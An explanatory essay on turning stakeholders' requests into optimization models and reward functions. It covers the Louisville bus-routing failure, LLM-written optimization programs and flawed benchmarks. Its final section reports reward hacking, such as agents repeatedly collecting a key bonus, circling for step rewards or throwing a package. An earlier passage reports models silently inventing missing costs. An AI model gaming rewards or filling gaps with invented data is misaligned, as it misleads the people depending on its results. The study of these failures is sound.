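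AlphaRoute sent the district a spreadsheet of questions, and the two sides completed the first version in June 2021. The district's main objective was to "increase overall efficiency in order to improve student experience", with later starts for older pupils, less crowded buses and shorter rides. AlphaRoute's notes translated this as fewer buses and later starts for most middle and high schools. Shorter rides were no longer a goal, although the model still had a maximum ride time. The company also changed many of the district's figures:

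| Setting | District's answer | AlphaRoute's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Time at each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time per pupil | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the opening bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Longest ride | Formerly 60 minutes, since extended | 70 minutes, or 90 to magnet schools |
| High-school pupils per bus | 66, ideally fewer | 55 |

(Magnet schools are specialized schools that take pupils from across the district.) Prismatic concludes that AlphaRoute ignored the district's concern about crowding, which seems too harsh, since the last change leaves more room on each bus. The other changes made it easier to plan with fewer buses but harder to keep to the timetable. For a run with 12 stops and 48 pupils, the time spent at stops would be:

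    District:     12 × 60 + 48 × 10 = 1,200 seconds = 20 minutes
    AlphaRoute:   12 × 30 + 48 × 5  =   600 seconds = 10 minutes

If the district's figures were right, a bus would lose 10 minutes on each run and could be half an hour behind by the end of its third. Nearly two-thirds of the buses had three runs each morning. But the question marks suggest that the district didn't know the true figures either.

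Prismatic considers another setting the most damaging. The district allowed buses to arrive up to 40 minutes after afternoon dismissal, and some staff believed they had told AlphaRoute that this was only for exceptional cases. The company's progress reports treated it as generally acceptable:

    Meant:   buses are there at dismissal; a few may come up to 40 minutes late
    Model:   every bus comes no more than 40 minutes after dismissal

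A plan in which every bus is 40 minutes late meets the second condition. Staff had drawn up the previous year's routes themselves with a larger allowance of 55 minutes, but Prismatic found that the new plan used its allowance widely. A cap on the number of late buses, or a penalty for each minute of delay, would have made the solver limit lateness.

AlphaRoute planned Louisville's bus routes as if every eligible pupil would ride. It did not ask how many actually rode until June 2023, after the board had approved the start times. The district apparently sent a list of everyone entitled to a seat. About 62,700 pupils were eligible, but drivers' counts from that December add up to only about 51,100. Some districts deliberately overbook their buses, and one assigns up to 150 high-school pupils to a single run because so few of them turn up. In Louisville, reserving seats for thousands of pupils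 who would never use them left the solver less room to shorten rides or allow for delays.

The spreadsheet limited how far pupils could walk to a stop but had no question about the roads they would cross. Under the finished plan, two pupils would have to cross Bardstown Road, a large road, where there was no crosswalk. AlphaRoute also didn't ask how much longer pupils in wheelchairs need to board. Prismatic acknowledges that bus stops may have come up in other conversations, so the spreadsheet doesn't prove that nobody mentioned safety. *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids* (Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner, 2023) reports that Cincinnati, an earlier customer, had been dissatisfied with AlphaRoute's work and had to "physically evaluate each stop". It also quotes Aaron Schecter, who studies information systems and had not examined AlphaRoute's software.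 He said that a long walk to a bus stop might be "algorithmically correct", though parents wouldn't want their children walking that far at 6 a.m.

On 9 August 2023, the first day of school, some pupils waited for buses that never came, and others got home at nearly 10 p.m. The district then closed its schools for more than a week. In the GPS records, 68 percent of morning arrivals came after the opening bell. The share rose from 45 percent at schools starting at 7:40 to 82 percent at those starting at 9:40, as one would expect if delays built up from run to run. Some buses may have been wrongly recorded as late, because the district had not properly set up the GPS boundaries around its schools. The superintendent, Marty Pollio, said the new schedule had no room for error, while the old one had some.

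#### Late routes and ignored warnings

Some of the problems did not come from formalization. According to Prismatic, the plan had no stops for about 1,500 pupils who had kept their places under the old rules, and it left out most of the pupils at two schools. Nobody had misunderstood whether these children needed a bus, so the cause was probably bad data or a bug.

The routes were also late. The district had expected the first of them in March but received the final version on 17 July, about three weeks before school began. District leaders had kept the transport department out of the planning and turned down its director's request to join. When the department's route coordinators saw the routes in mid-July, they immediately found many of the problems. Leaders went ahead even though, several days before school started, they had a report listing more than 70 schools where buses were expected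 to run 20 to 30 minutes late.

Late delivery can explain much of the confusion in August, but it explains the winter delays less well. In January 2024, Prismatic's observers visited 12 schools in the morning and saw at least one bus arrive after the bell at 10 of them. That suggests a fault in the plan itself, although the driver shortage may have contributed.

#### What AlphaRoute and the district replied

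AlphaRoute said it had changed the settings at the district's direction (WHAS11's *Auditing company blames JCPS and AlphaRoute for August bus fiasco*). Its chief executive, John Hanlon, told Louisville Public Media that the company had delivered what it intended as the final routes in May. He said the district then asked for a new version but didn't send the data until mid-June. Emails the broadcaster obtained confirm that the district sent files for a "final scenario" on 13 June. Prismatic answered that the May routes were incomplete and that AlphaRoute had shared them only so that staff could check the stops (Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board*).

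The two companies also disagree about some 5,000 stops that district staff added after the July delivery, often without allowing extra time for them. Prismatic estimates that staff added nearly all of them to repair AlphaRoute's plan. Hanlon says that the plan covered every school and that fewer than 100 pupils lacked a morning or afternoon stop. Both accounts could be partly right if the district's June files left out some pupils, but neither AlphaRoute nor the district could tell Prismatic exactly why staff had added the stops.

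Hanlon accuses Prismatic of a conflict of interest because it also advises districts on bus routes. Prismatic replies that it sells neither algorithms nor routing software. Prismatic's consulting work is a reason to be cautious about its judgements, but AlphaRoute does not dispute that it changed the settings, only who ordered the changes.

The district agreed with 16 of Prismatic's 17 recommendations, according to Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* (2024). It objected mainly to the lead auditor's statements to the board, including her suggestion that the district had ignored earlier advice. Pollio said that in hindsight he would have stopped adding bus stops after 25 July (WHAS11's *'I think we have improved'*). That would have protected the timetable, but some children would have started the year without a bus. The district's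 guesses about loading times had been on file for two years, and it could have replaced them with measurements by having a few drivers time their stops.

### How San Francisco's families chose schools

San Francisco's school district used a system that depended on assumptions about families that turned out to be wrong. From 2011, families ranked as many schools as they liked, and an algorithm matched children to places. Elementary schools gave priority to siblings of current pupils, then to children from the areas with the lowest test scores. The district's first goal was to reduce segregation, but the algorithm had no term for it. It followed families' rankings as far as the priorities and the number of places allowed. Schools would become more mixed only if families from different areas applied to the same ones.

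Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, compared the assumptions behind a school assignment algorithm with interviews, online discussions and the applications of 4,594 children entering kindergarten in 2017. The designers had expected families to know the schools, understand the system and rank their choices honestly. But one parent compared touring schools to a full-time job, and none of the 13 parents interviewed felt they clearly understood the algorithm. Another parent, who had no car, said she could not take a small child with special needs three blocks uphill in the rain. If she leaves a school off her list for that reason, the algorithm treats it as one she doesn't want.

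The neighbourhood priority worked very well by the algorithm's standard. Of the children who qualified for it, 96 percent got their first choice, compared with 58 percent of the others. But the qualifying children enrolled in schools where an average of 45 percent of third-graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57.2 percent at the other children's schools. The priority still seems to have helped, since the average at the qualifying children's neighbourhood schools was 31.6 percent.

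Children with priority also had shorter lists, averaging 5.5 schools compared with 11.6. Their families may have had less time to research schools, or may have been confident of getting a place they wanted. Robertson and colleagues can't say which, and they acknowledge that they interviewed too few low-income, Black and Hispanic families, whose choices most needed explaining.

In December 2018, more than seven years after the system began, the school board found that segregation had increased and voted to replace the system. In 2020 the board approved a new policy based on zones, but the district postponed it (SFUSD, *April 2025 Update*, 2025). In October 2026 the board backed a move towards neighbourhood schools instead. It will take a final vote in April 2027, and the new system will start with children who enrol for 2028–29, according to SFUSD (2026).

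### Showing people different plans

One way to uncover a missing condition is to show people several good plans that differ as much as possible. Modellers call this modelling to generate alternatives. Brill and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, known as hop-skip-jump, in 1982. It works like this:

1. Find the best plan.
2. Decide how much worse an alternative may be, such as 10 percent.
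3. Within that limit, find the plan that uses as few elements of the earlier plans as possible.
4. Repeat until no substantially new plans appear, then show people the results.

Suppose a bus has to serve Elm Street, Oak Street and Ash Street, and the district wants to spend as little driving time as possible:

| Possible stop | Streets served | Driving time |
|---|---|---|
| Car park | Elm, Oak | 5 minutes |
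| Library | Ash | 5 minutes |
| Church | Elm | 4 minutes |
| Shop | Oak, Ash | 7 minutes |

The best plan uses the car park and the library and takes 10 minutes. When the solver has to avoid those two stops but may choose a plan up to 10 percent longer, it finds one that uses the church and the shop and takes exactly 11 minutes. A parent who compares the two plans may notice that the car park is on the far side of a main road. The modeller can then add a rule against crossing that road, which makes the second plan the best.

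The parent didn't have to think of the rule in advance. *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (2020) likewise points out that the method can produce plans that meet goals nobody can state clearly as a formula. Combining several goals in one objective requires a formula for each.

Each alternative requires another run of the solver, which can be slow for a large model, and people have to study the results. A small allowance can also exclude a useful alternative. If the church and the shop took 12 minutes, a 10 percent allowance would exclude them, and the parent would never see a plan without the car park. And if all the alternatives have the same fault, comparing them may not reveal it. If every plan for Louisville had included late afternoon buses, the lateness could have looked unavoidable.

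### Learning rules from yes and no

Constraint acquisition is a way to learn rules from people's judgements of examples. The user either supplies acceptable and unacceptable solutions at the start, which is the passive form, or judges examples that the program chooses, which is the interactive form. *Learning to Learn in Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023) describes the usual interactive procedure. The program starts with a list of candidate constraints and looks for an example that meets every rule learned so far but breaks at least one candidate. If the user accepts the example, the program deletes every candidate it breaks. If the user rejects it, the program shows the user smaller parts of it until it has identified a rule. The program repeats this until no such example remains.

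Suppose Ann, Ben and Cy each work one shift. The ward needs Ann or Ben on every shift to cover emergencies, so the two must work different shifts, but the manager has never said so. Each of the three candidate constraints forbids one pair from sharing a shift: Ann and Ben, Ann and Cy, or Ben and Cy.

| Question to the manager | Answer | What the program learns |
|---|---|---|
| All three work early? | No | At least one candidate is a real rule |
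| Ann and Ben work early, with Cy undecided? | No | Ann and Ben may not share a shift |
| Ann and Cy work early, Ben late? | Yes | Ann and Cy may share a shift |
| Ann works early, Ben and Cy late? | Yes | Ben and Cy may share a shift |

Four questions are enough here, but 20 nurses would form 190 pairs, and a real ward has many other kinds of rules. *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023) names the large number of questions as one of the main limitations. Better algorithms can greatly reduce that number. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) reports that the number of questions per constraint grows in proportion to the size of the example for the algorithm MultiAcq, but only with the logarithm of that size for QuAcq. With 1,000 variables, that means roughly 1,000 questions versus 10, ignoring constant factors.

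The program can learn only rules that are on its list of candidates. A transport coordinator in Louisville who saw a plan with one bus 40 minutes late might well have accepted it as an exception. The program would then have deleted the candidate rule that every bus must arrive by dismissal, and later plans could have included any number of late buses. To prevent this, someone would have to think of adding a candidate rule that limits how many buses may be late.

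## Language models that write optimization models

Constraint acquisition finds rules by asking a person many questions. A language model can write a whole optimization model from one description without asking any, which is much quicker but gives the person no chance to correct a rule along the way. Here is an invented description of the kind that researchers use to test language models:

> A school is taking 130 pupils on a trip. A coach seats 50 and costs £400. A minibus seats 15 and costs £150. The school has three drivers. What is the cheapest way to transport everyone?

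The language model picks out the data, defines the decision variables and writes the objective and constraints:

    Data:         130 pupils; 50 and 15 seats; £400 and £150; 3 drivers
    Variables:    x coaches and y minibuses (whole numbers, not negative)
    Objective:    minimize 400x + 150y
    Constraints:  50x + 15y ≥ 130     (a seat for every pupil)
                  x + y ≤ 3           (a driver for every vehicle)

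It then translates this into code. For the solver Gurobi, the last constraint becomes `m.addConstr(x + y <= 3)`. The solver finds the cheapest plan, three coaches for £1,200.

Suppose the language model leaves out the constraint on drivers. The solver returns two coaches and two minibuses, which have exactly 130 seats and cost £1,100. The program runs without an error and the plan seems to save £100, but on the day of the trip one of the four vehicles has no driver.

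### Kinds of error

Li and colleagues list 83 kinds of error in such programs, of which 18 concern the objective, 18 the variables, 31 the constraints and 16 the code. One objective error turns a hard constraint into a soft one. In their example, a chemical tank must never fall below a safety level, but the program only penalizes a shortfall, so the solver lets the level drop whenever that improves the overall objective. A common variable error is to allow fractions, which in the school's case would produce a plan with 2.6 coaches for £1,040.

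Four of the constraint errors are especially likely to change what a stakeholder asked for. The first is misreading a rule. In the stock-planning problems of Lian and colleagues, a shop that runs out of a basic product may substitute the premium one, but not the other way round. In pilot experiments, programs written by four leading language models reversed this rule about 35 percent of the time.

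A program can also lack a business rule that everyone in the trade takes for granted. The school's description doesn't mention that driving a coach requires a special licence. If only two of the three drivers have one, the supposedly correct plan with three coaches is impossible. Two coaches and a minibus seat only 115 people, so the school would have to hire another driver.

Applying a limit at the wrong level of aggregation is another error. Suppose a district gives three schools £3,000 between them for trips:

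    Meant:    cost₁ + cost₂ + cost₃ ≤ 3,000
    Written:  cost₁ ≤ 1,000,  cost₂ ≤ 1,000,  cost₃ ≤ 1,000

The second version forbids the £1,200 trip even if the other two schools spend only £800 each.

The last of the four is an inequality that points the wrong way. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMIND*, print a case from a production problem. A factory can store 15,000 cubic metres of goods in its own warehouse and rent outside space for the rest:

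    Correct:  outside space ≥ total volume − 15,000
    Written:  outside space ≤ total volume − 15,000

In September the factory had 25,500 cubic metres of goods and needed to store 10,500 of them in rented space. The constraint as written only stopped it from renting more space than that. Since renting costs money, the solver rented none. The researchers' system then returned the plan to the language model, which worked through the volumes month by month and reversed the inequality.

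Li and colleagues had specialists examine 6,292 programs by 13 language models. They found variable errors in 1,126 programs, constraint errors in 571 and objective errors in 92. Another 675 had coding errors, but one small model, Qwen3-4b, wrote 397 of those. The models usually specified correctly what to minimize or maximize, and more often made mistakes in defining what the solver could choose and which choices were allowed.

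### The newest scores

*NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, October 2026) is one of the newest tests and is more realistic than most. It separates the description from the data, as many organizations do. The text explains the goal and the rules, while the numbers are in tables. In some versions, the tables include irrelevant columns. In others, the language model has to calculate a missing number or forecast it from past values.

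For the school trip, the number of pupils might come from a table with separate columns for enrolment, signed permission slips and attendance at earlier trips. Choosing the wrong column would produce a plan for the wrong number of children, even if the rest of the plan were correct. AlphaRoute had a similar problem in Louisville, where it planned for every eligible pupil instead of those who rode the bus.

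Liu and colleagues tested ten language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the strongest scored no more than 0.77 out of 1. Companies have since released stronger ones, which will probably do better. The score isn't the share of correct programs, however. A program that doesn't run gets 0, and any other program gets a score for how close it comes to the true optimal value, the value of the objective in the best solution:

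    score = 1 − |program's value − true value| ÷ |true value|     (at least 0)

    Trip with a driver missing:  1 − |1,100 − 1,200| ÷ 1,200 = 0.92

A graded score makes sense when the language model forecasts a number, because nobody can expect it to be exact. But it also gives 92 percent of the marks to a plan that leaves 15 children in a minibus without a driver. An average score of 0.77 could therefore include many programs that get the cost nearly right but are useless in practice.

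#### Copying numbers

Some failures have little to do with understanding the request. *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes modelling, or choosing the right structure, from binding, or putting every number in its proper place. The school trip has only six numbers, so binding is easy. A delivery company with 100 vehicles and 200 routes could have 20,000 costs, and misplacing one could change the plan without causing an error message.

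To test the two abilities separately, the researchers built Text2Opt-Bench, a set of problems in 12 categories with up to thousands of variables. Across more than ten language models, accuracy fell sharply as the amount of data grew, even when the problem's structure was simple. *OR-LLM-Bench*, an earlier version of the work by Gao, Ge and colleagues, reports a task on which the small language model GPT-5 nano lost more than half its performance beyond about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

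Binding errors are easier to fix than misunderstandings. When the researchers put the numbers into well-organized files that the code could read, so the language model didn't have to copy them, accuracy rose by 12 to 27 percentage points under the ideal condition of perfectly sorted data. In a more practical version, they trained a small language model only to bind data, and it matched a model over four times its size that had learned the whole task. Verification can also catch binding errors, because the correct numbers are in the tables.

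A correct program can still be slow to solve. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) compares programs by 11 language models with experts' programs on 561 tasks. For every language model, most of the correct programs took longer to solve than the experts' programs. If a planner has to stop the solver early, the slower program may give a worse plan than the expert's program would have given in the same time.

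#### Programs that run but give the wrong answer

Lian and colleagues designed RetailOpt-190 to test language models on problems with many interacting rules. It contains 190 stock-planning problems for an imaginary retailer, made from 38 scenarios with five sets of numbers each. Goods expire, storage is limited and some products can replace others. An answer usually counts as correct only if its total cost is within 0.01 percent of the reference value.

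| Language model | Programs that returned a plan | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 173 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 137 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, told to reason in four steps | 178 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with automatic checks and repairs as well | 190 | 59 |

DeepSeek's programs returned a plan that the solver accepted in 91.1 percent of cases, but only 0.5 percent of its answers were correct. Claude did much better, although more than two-thirds of its plans were wrong. The repairs made 12 more of Claude's programs run but did not increase the number of correct answers, so in effect they hid 12 failures that had been visible. Three smaller language models got no answer right at this tolerance, with or without help.

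The leading language models make far fewer mistakes on shorter problems. Li and colleagues left GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro out of their study because the two models made too few errors on the 484 problems to analyse. Nearly half of those problems came from a collection that Liu and colleagues describe as high-school level. Chen and colleagues report that scores of 90 to 95 percent were already common on some of the earliest collections by 2025.

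### When the optimal values match

Most tests compare only the program's optimal value with the reference. To see why this can mislead, give the school a fourth driver:

| | Three drivers | Four drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | £1,200 | £1,100 |
| Program without the driver rule | £1,100 | £1,100 |

With four drivers, both programs choose two coaches and two minibuses, so the faulty one passes the test. It will fail as soon as a driver calls in sick. (Changing the number of drivers and solving again would expose the error.)

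Li and colleagues measured how often this happens by having specialists read programs whose optimal values matched. Across the 13 language models, 580 of the 4,788 matching programs, or about one in eight, contained an error. The share ranged from 1 percent to 31.1 percent, depending on the language model. These figures are better evidence of hidden errors than the RetailOpt scores, because people checked the rules in each program as well as its result.

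The choice of measure can also change how models rank. SIRL, a small language model trained with feedback from solvers, matched 437 of 484 optimal values, the most of any model tested. The general-purpose Kimi-K2.5 matched 429. But 412 of Kimi's programs were fully correct, compared with 348 of SIRL's. A company that chose between the two by checking answers would have picked the one with fewer correct programs. SIRL's training may partly explain this, since feedback from a solver doesn't reveal a missing constraint when the answer is right.

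Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, score each part of a program separately. For constraints, they use two measures:

    precision = correct constraints ÷ all constraints written
    recall    = correct constraints ÷ all constraints needed

The trip program without the driver rule contains one of the two constraints it needs and no incorrect ones, so its precision is 100 percent and its recall is 50 percent. In one of Refai and Ahmed's examples, a language model wrote a program to assign aircraft to routes. The program included two of the four necessary constraints and one that was not in the reference, so its precision was 67 percent and its recall was 50 percent. It still reached the exact optimal value.

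Recall is the more useful measure here. The extra constraint only said that the numbers could not be negative, which would normally do no harm in an aircraft plan. In a problem about packing items under a weight limit, the same harmless addition often lowered the precision of the small language model LLaMA 3.1 by a third. The researchers also found that including every needed constraint mattered more for the solution than leaving out superfluous ones. GPT-5 found every constraint in both problems with all six prompts they tried, but the study covered only four standard problems.

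### Wrong answer keys

A language model can also fail a test because the reference answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, examined three of the hardest collections of test problems and found faults in 30 to 60 percent of the problems. Some lacked data or had no possible solution, and others had a wrong reference answer. Specialists in operations research spent more than a month correcting them.

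In one, eight cities share medical supplies at the lowest transport cost. City 6 has two units to spare and City 2 has one, while City 3 needs two units and City 0 needs one. The problem gives a cost per unit for each route:

    City 6 to City 3:  2 units × 1 = 2
    City 2 to City 0:  1 unit  × 2 = 2
    Total cost:                      4

The answer key incorrectly listed 6, so a language model that found the cheapest plan would have been marked wrong. A model could have been marked correct if an error in its program led it to 6.

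After the corrections, the average accuracy of OpenAI's small language model gpt-oss-20b rose from between 40 and 60 percent to between 70 and 90 percent, with the same method of answering. Many of the errors that earlier studies blamed on language models were therefore errors in the tests. These error rates are for the corrected problems:

| Collection | gpt-oss-20b, first attempt | GPT-5, first attempt | GPT-5, with hints and five rounds |
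|---|---|---|---|
| IndustryOR | 33% | 21% | 15% |
| Mamo-Complex | 30% | 12% | 7% |
| OptMATH | 24% | 10% | 10% |

The hints were experts' notes on recurring mistakes in a particular type of problem, such as swapping a warehouse's inflows and outflows. Between rounds, the language model received the solver's output and could revise its program. The true error rates could be somewhat higher, because Chen and colleagues also compared only optimal values.

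Lian and colleagues measured a 34 percent error rate on IndustryOR for Claude Opus 4.6, which is newer than GPT-5. If they used the test's uncorrected answers, faults in the test could explain much of the difference.

RetailOpt-190 may have a similar problem. Lian and colleagues write that its descriptions deliberately leave out the equations and the starting conditions, such as the warehouses containing no old stock on the first day. If a program omits this condition, the solver can use unlimited free goods, and the total cost falls to almost nothing. This is a real modelling error, and a person would probably notice a year of free supplies.

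But the sample description in the same paper contains equations, with an instruction to implement them exactly. One equation divides every order among the warehouses in fixed proportions, whereas the paper's reference model lets the solver choose an amount for each warehouse. If the answer key is based on the reference model, a program that follows the description could be marked wrong. The 0.5 percent is therefore weak evidence of how often language models misunderstand a request, though it is still a good reason not to trust a program just because it runs.

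### Requests that nobody has cleaned up

Correcting ambiguous test problems makes a test fairer, but it also makes the problems less like real requests. One IndustryOR problem called for a plan "minimizing costs and maximizing coverage area" without specifying how to trade one for the other. Another referred to "units of products", but its answer key allowed fractions of a unit. Chen and colleagues resolved such ambiguities by hand, for example by adding a sentence, and accepted two answers when both readings were reasonable. The corrected problems therefore test how well a language model translates a request that an expert has already clarified.

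Stakeholders' requests usually leave out details that an optimization model needs. A headteacher who wants "the cheapest transport that gets everyone there" may not mention the number of drivers, let alone their licences. A language model's high score on complete word problems doesn't show whether it would ask about missing details, make sensible assumptions about them or ignore them.

Some problems in the old tests lacked data. One listed two of the costs of assigning aircraft to routes and then said "and so on". Chen and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's o-series language models filled such gaps with plausible numbers. The researchers used those numbers to complete the problems and then checked them by hand. That is a practical way to repair a test, but in a plan for a real airline, invented costs would be a silent failure. Louisville's staff put question marks beside their guesses at loading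 times, which at least showed that someone needed to measure them.

Larger problems from industry have the same limitation. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026) describes MIPLIB-NL, a collection based on 223 industrial optimization models with between a thousand and a million variables. Experts wrote its descriptions by working backwards from the finished models. If the original modeller misunderstood the company or forgot a rule, the description contains the same mistake, and a language model that reproduces it is scored as correct.

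*I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that helps people schedule meetings interactively, a task where their preferences matter more than a textbook answer. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, combined a language model with constraint programming, which finds choices that satisfy a set of conditions. Almost any office worker can ask for a meeting to be scheduled, but few would state their request as completely as a word problem does.

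Suppose Maya asks for an hour with her team "early next week, but not too early". A program could encode this as Monday or Tuesday, from 10 a.m. onward, and offer Monday at 10. Maya replies that she wants a day to prepare first, so "not too early" referred to the day, not the hour. The program must then add a constraint that excludes Monday, and it may have to drop the 10 a.m. limit, since Maya might accept 9 on Tuesday.

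An answer key written before this exchange could not have identified the correct meeting. In Drossman and colleagues' simulated conversations about school timetables, the language model also found the best schedule far more often after showing the stakeholder several proposals. Most tests use word problems, with no stakeholder to consult. Even when the language model gets several attempts, as in Chen and colleagues' five rounds, the feedback comes from the solver. That feedback could show that Monday at 10 is free, but not that Maya needs Monday to prepare.

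## Language models that write reward functions

Language models can also write reward functions for agents that learn by trial and error. Such a reward function has to both specify what the stakeholder wants and help the agent learn how to do it.

An agent in a simple computer game might have to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on the other side. A reward of 1 for reaching the goal matches the stakeholder's request, but an agent that wanders at random may never get there, and so never receive a reward to learn from. Designers usually add smaller rewards for progress, such as 0.2 for picking up the key, a practice called reward shaping. This can make learning much easier, but the stakeholder never asked for the added rewards.

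### From a task sentence to reward code

Two systems from 2023, Eureka and Text2Reward, set the pattern for much of the later work. Such a system works roughly like this:

1. A person describes the task in a sentence. The language model also receives a description of the environment, including the quantities that its code may read, such as the agent's position and what it is carrying.
2. The language model writes one or more candidate reward functions, usually in Python.
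3. A learning algorithm trains an agent in simulation with each candidate.
4. The system measures how well the agents did and reports the results to the language model.
5. The language model revises the best candidate, and the system trains new agents.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) explains that Eureka describes the environment by giving the language model the environment's source code. Eureka's reports show how the value of each part of the reward changed during training. Text2Reward relies on comments from people instead of such reports. In Eureka's original tests, its rewards outperformed those of human experts on most tasks.

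### Who decides what counts as success

Eureka needs a measure of success to compare its candidates, and a person has to write one for every task. Part of the request is therefore already formalized before the language model writes any code. When Cardenoso and Caarls ran Eureka, they used measures like these:

| Task sentence | Measure of success |
|---|---|
| "Make the ant run forward as fast as possible" | Average forward speed |
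| "Make the quadcopter reach and hover near a fixed position" | Average distance from that position |
| "Open the cabinet door" | Share of the time that the drawer is open by at least 0.35 |

(The last sentence uses the word "door", but the measure is the position of a drawer.) If a stakeholder also cared how the ant ran, average speed wouldn't capture that, and nothing in the score would lead the language model to change the reward.

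Cardenoso and Caarls built LEARN-Opt, a system in which the language model also writes the measures of success. It generates three programs, each of which selects a candidate reward function by its own measure, and the majority choice wins. The best result from ten runs was about as good as Eureka's or better on all five tasks. On average, though, the rewards from both systems did worse than the simulator's built-in reward on every task. A user would therefore need several runs and a way to tell which one had gone well. Cardenoso and Caarls used their own hand-written measures for that, so a person still had to formalize success.

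### A key worth ten times as much as the goal

Suppose the reward function pays 0.2 every time the agent picks up the key, and the game allows the agent to drop it again. Learning agents usually count later rewards for less. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward that arrives two steps from now is worth 0.99² of its full value. An agent that keeps dropping the key and picking it up again collects the bonus every second step:

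    0.2 + 0.2 × 0.99² + 0.2 × 0.99⁴ + …  =  0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.99²)  ≈  10

Reaching the goal gives a reward of at most 1. Even if the game ended after 100 steps, the trick would still yield about 6.4, so an agent that learns well will never open the door.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a one-time bonus, the obvious repair, can change which route the agent prefers. If the door were already open, walking straight to the goal in 10 steps would be worth 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90. A 16-step detour that picks up the useless key on the eighth step would be worth 0.85 for reaching the goal plus 0.18 for the key, or 1.03.

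Potential-based shaping removes both incentives. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives every situation a value, called its potential, and the agent receives the change in potential as an extra reward:

    extra reward = 0.99 × potential after the step − potential before it

Let the potential be 0.2 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise:

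    Picking up the key:          0.99 × 0.2 − 0     =  0.198
    Dropping it one step later:  0.99 × 0   − 0.2   = −0.2
    Both, seen from the pick-up: 0.198 − 0.99 × 0.2 =  0

The agent gains nothing by dropping the key and picking it up again. In a longer sequence, the potentials in the middle cancel in the same way:

    total extra reward over n steps = 0.99ⁿ × last potential − first potential

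If the potential is 0 whenever the game ends, every way of playing from the same start earns the same total extra reward. The shaping therefore can't change which way of playing is best, but the agent still gets immediate feedback that picking up the key was progress. If the underlying reward misstates the request, potential-based shaping leaves that mistake in place.

### Broken code, weak rewards and wrong rewards

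A faulty reward function can fail in three ways. The code may crash, which anyone will notice. It may run but teach the agent nothing, so training makes no visible progress. Or it may teach the agent the wrong thing, in which case the agent's reward keeps rising and training appears to go well.

Wang and colleagues compared rewards in several small games, including the one with the key and the door (DoorKey). The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote reward functions that, like most hand-made ones, did not have to follow the potential-based form. These are the average success rates over ten runs:

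| Game | No shaping | Language model, one attempt | Language model, up to three revisions | Human designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, large version | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

In LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava, agents did worse with the language model's help than without it. In DoorKey, the average success rate was 58.3 percent, but the reward functions varied widely in quality. Success rates for ten agents trained with the same reward function had a standard deviation of just 0.3 percentage points, compared with 47.5 points across ten different reward functions.

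One of the worst reward functions gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking forever is worth 0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 2, twice the reward for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and finished the game about 5 percent of the time.

Other reward functions misused the game's interface. Some referred to information that the documentation didn't list, which can crash the program. Others confused the numbers that stand for actions, which is harder to notice. If "pick up" is number 3 and "drop" is number 4, a reward function that is off by one will run without errors but reward the agent for dropping the key instead of picking it up. Rewards that were simply too weak were rare, and the researchers found them hard to distinguish from ordinary failures to learn.

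To catch such problems early, Wang and colleagues trained each agent for 500 games and then applied simple rules. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20 percent of the time, the language model received a warning that the agent might be collecting points without finishing. If the average reward and the success rate were both below 0.1, it received a warning that the reward might be too weak.

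The specific warnings may have contributed less than the table suggests. In KeyCorridor, the success rate was 11.5 percent when the language model saw only the scores before revising. It rose to 70.7 percent when the prompt also included a general list of common mistakes, and the further gain from specific warnings could be due to chance. When the researchers put the list and a complete description of the interface into the first prompt, revising afterwards showed no statistically reliable benefit in any of six comparisons across three language models and two games. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 99.5 percent success in DoorKey on the first attempt, and no accepted reward function misused the interface.

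The warning rule could also give false warnings. Wang and colleagues applied it to a simulated one-legged robot that hops forward as far as it can. Hopping has no finish line, so the program recorded a success rate of zero every time. The high rewards then triggered a warning in every round, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward in response. The robot finished with an average score of 525, compared with 882 after equally long training on the simulator's own reward.

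### Finishing the task in the wrong way

A measure of success can leave out instructions about how to do a task. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) told a simulated humanoid robot to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. The simulator's measure checks only whether the package arrives. With a reward from Eureka, the robot threw the package instead of pushing it.

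In the researchers' own system, GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks, watches videos of the trained robot and scores each subtask. At one stage the robot was moving the package by leaning its torso against it. The video analysis identified this, and the language model changed the reward:

    Before:  reward for moving the package forward
    After:   reward for moving the package forward
             × the weaker of the two hands' contact with it

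If either hand loses contact, the product is zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the revisions. The robot had been delivering the package reliably since early in the process, so the success rate alone gave no reason to keep revising.

Across four humanoid tasks, agreement with the instructions averaged 0.70, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, although Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. Another language model, GPT-4.1, judged the agreement from videos, so this comparison wouldn't reveal whether GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 tend to misread a movement in the same way.

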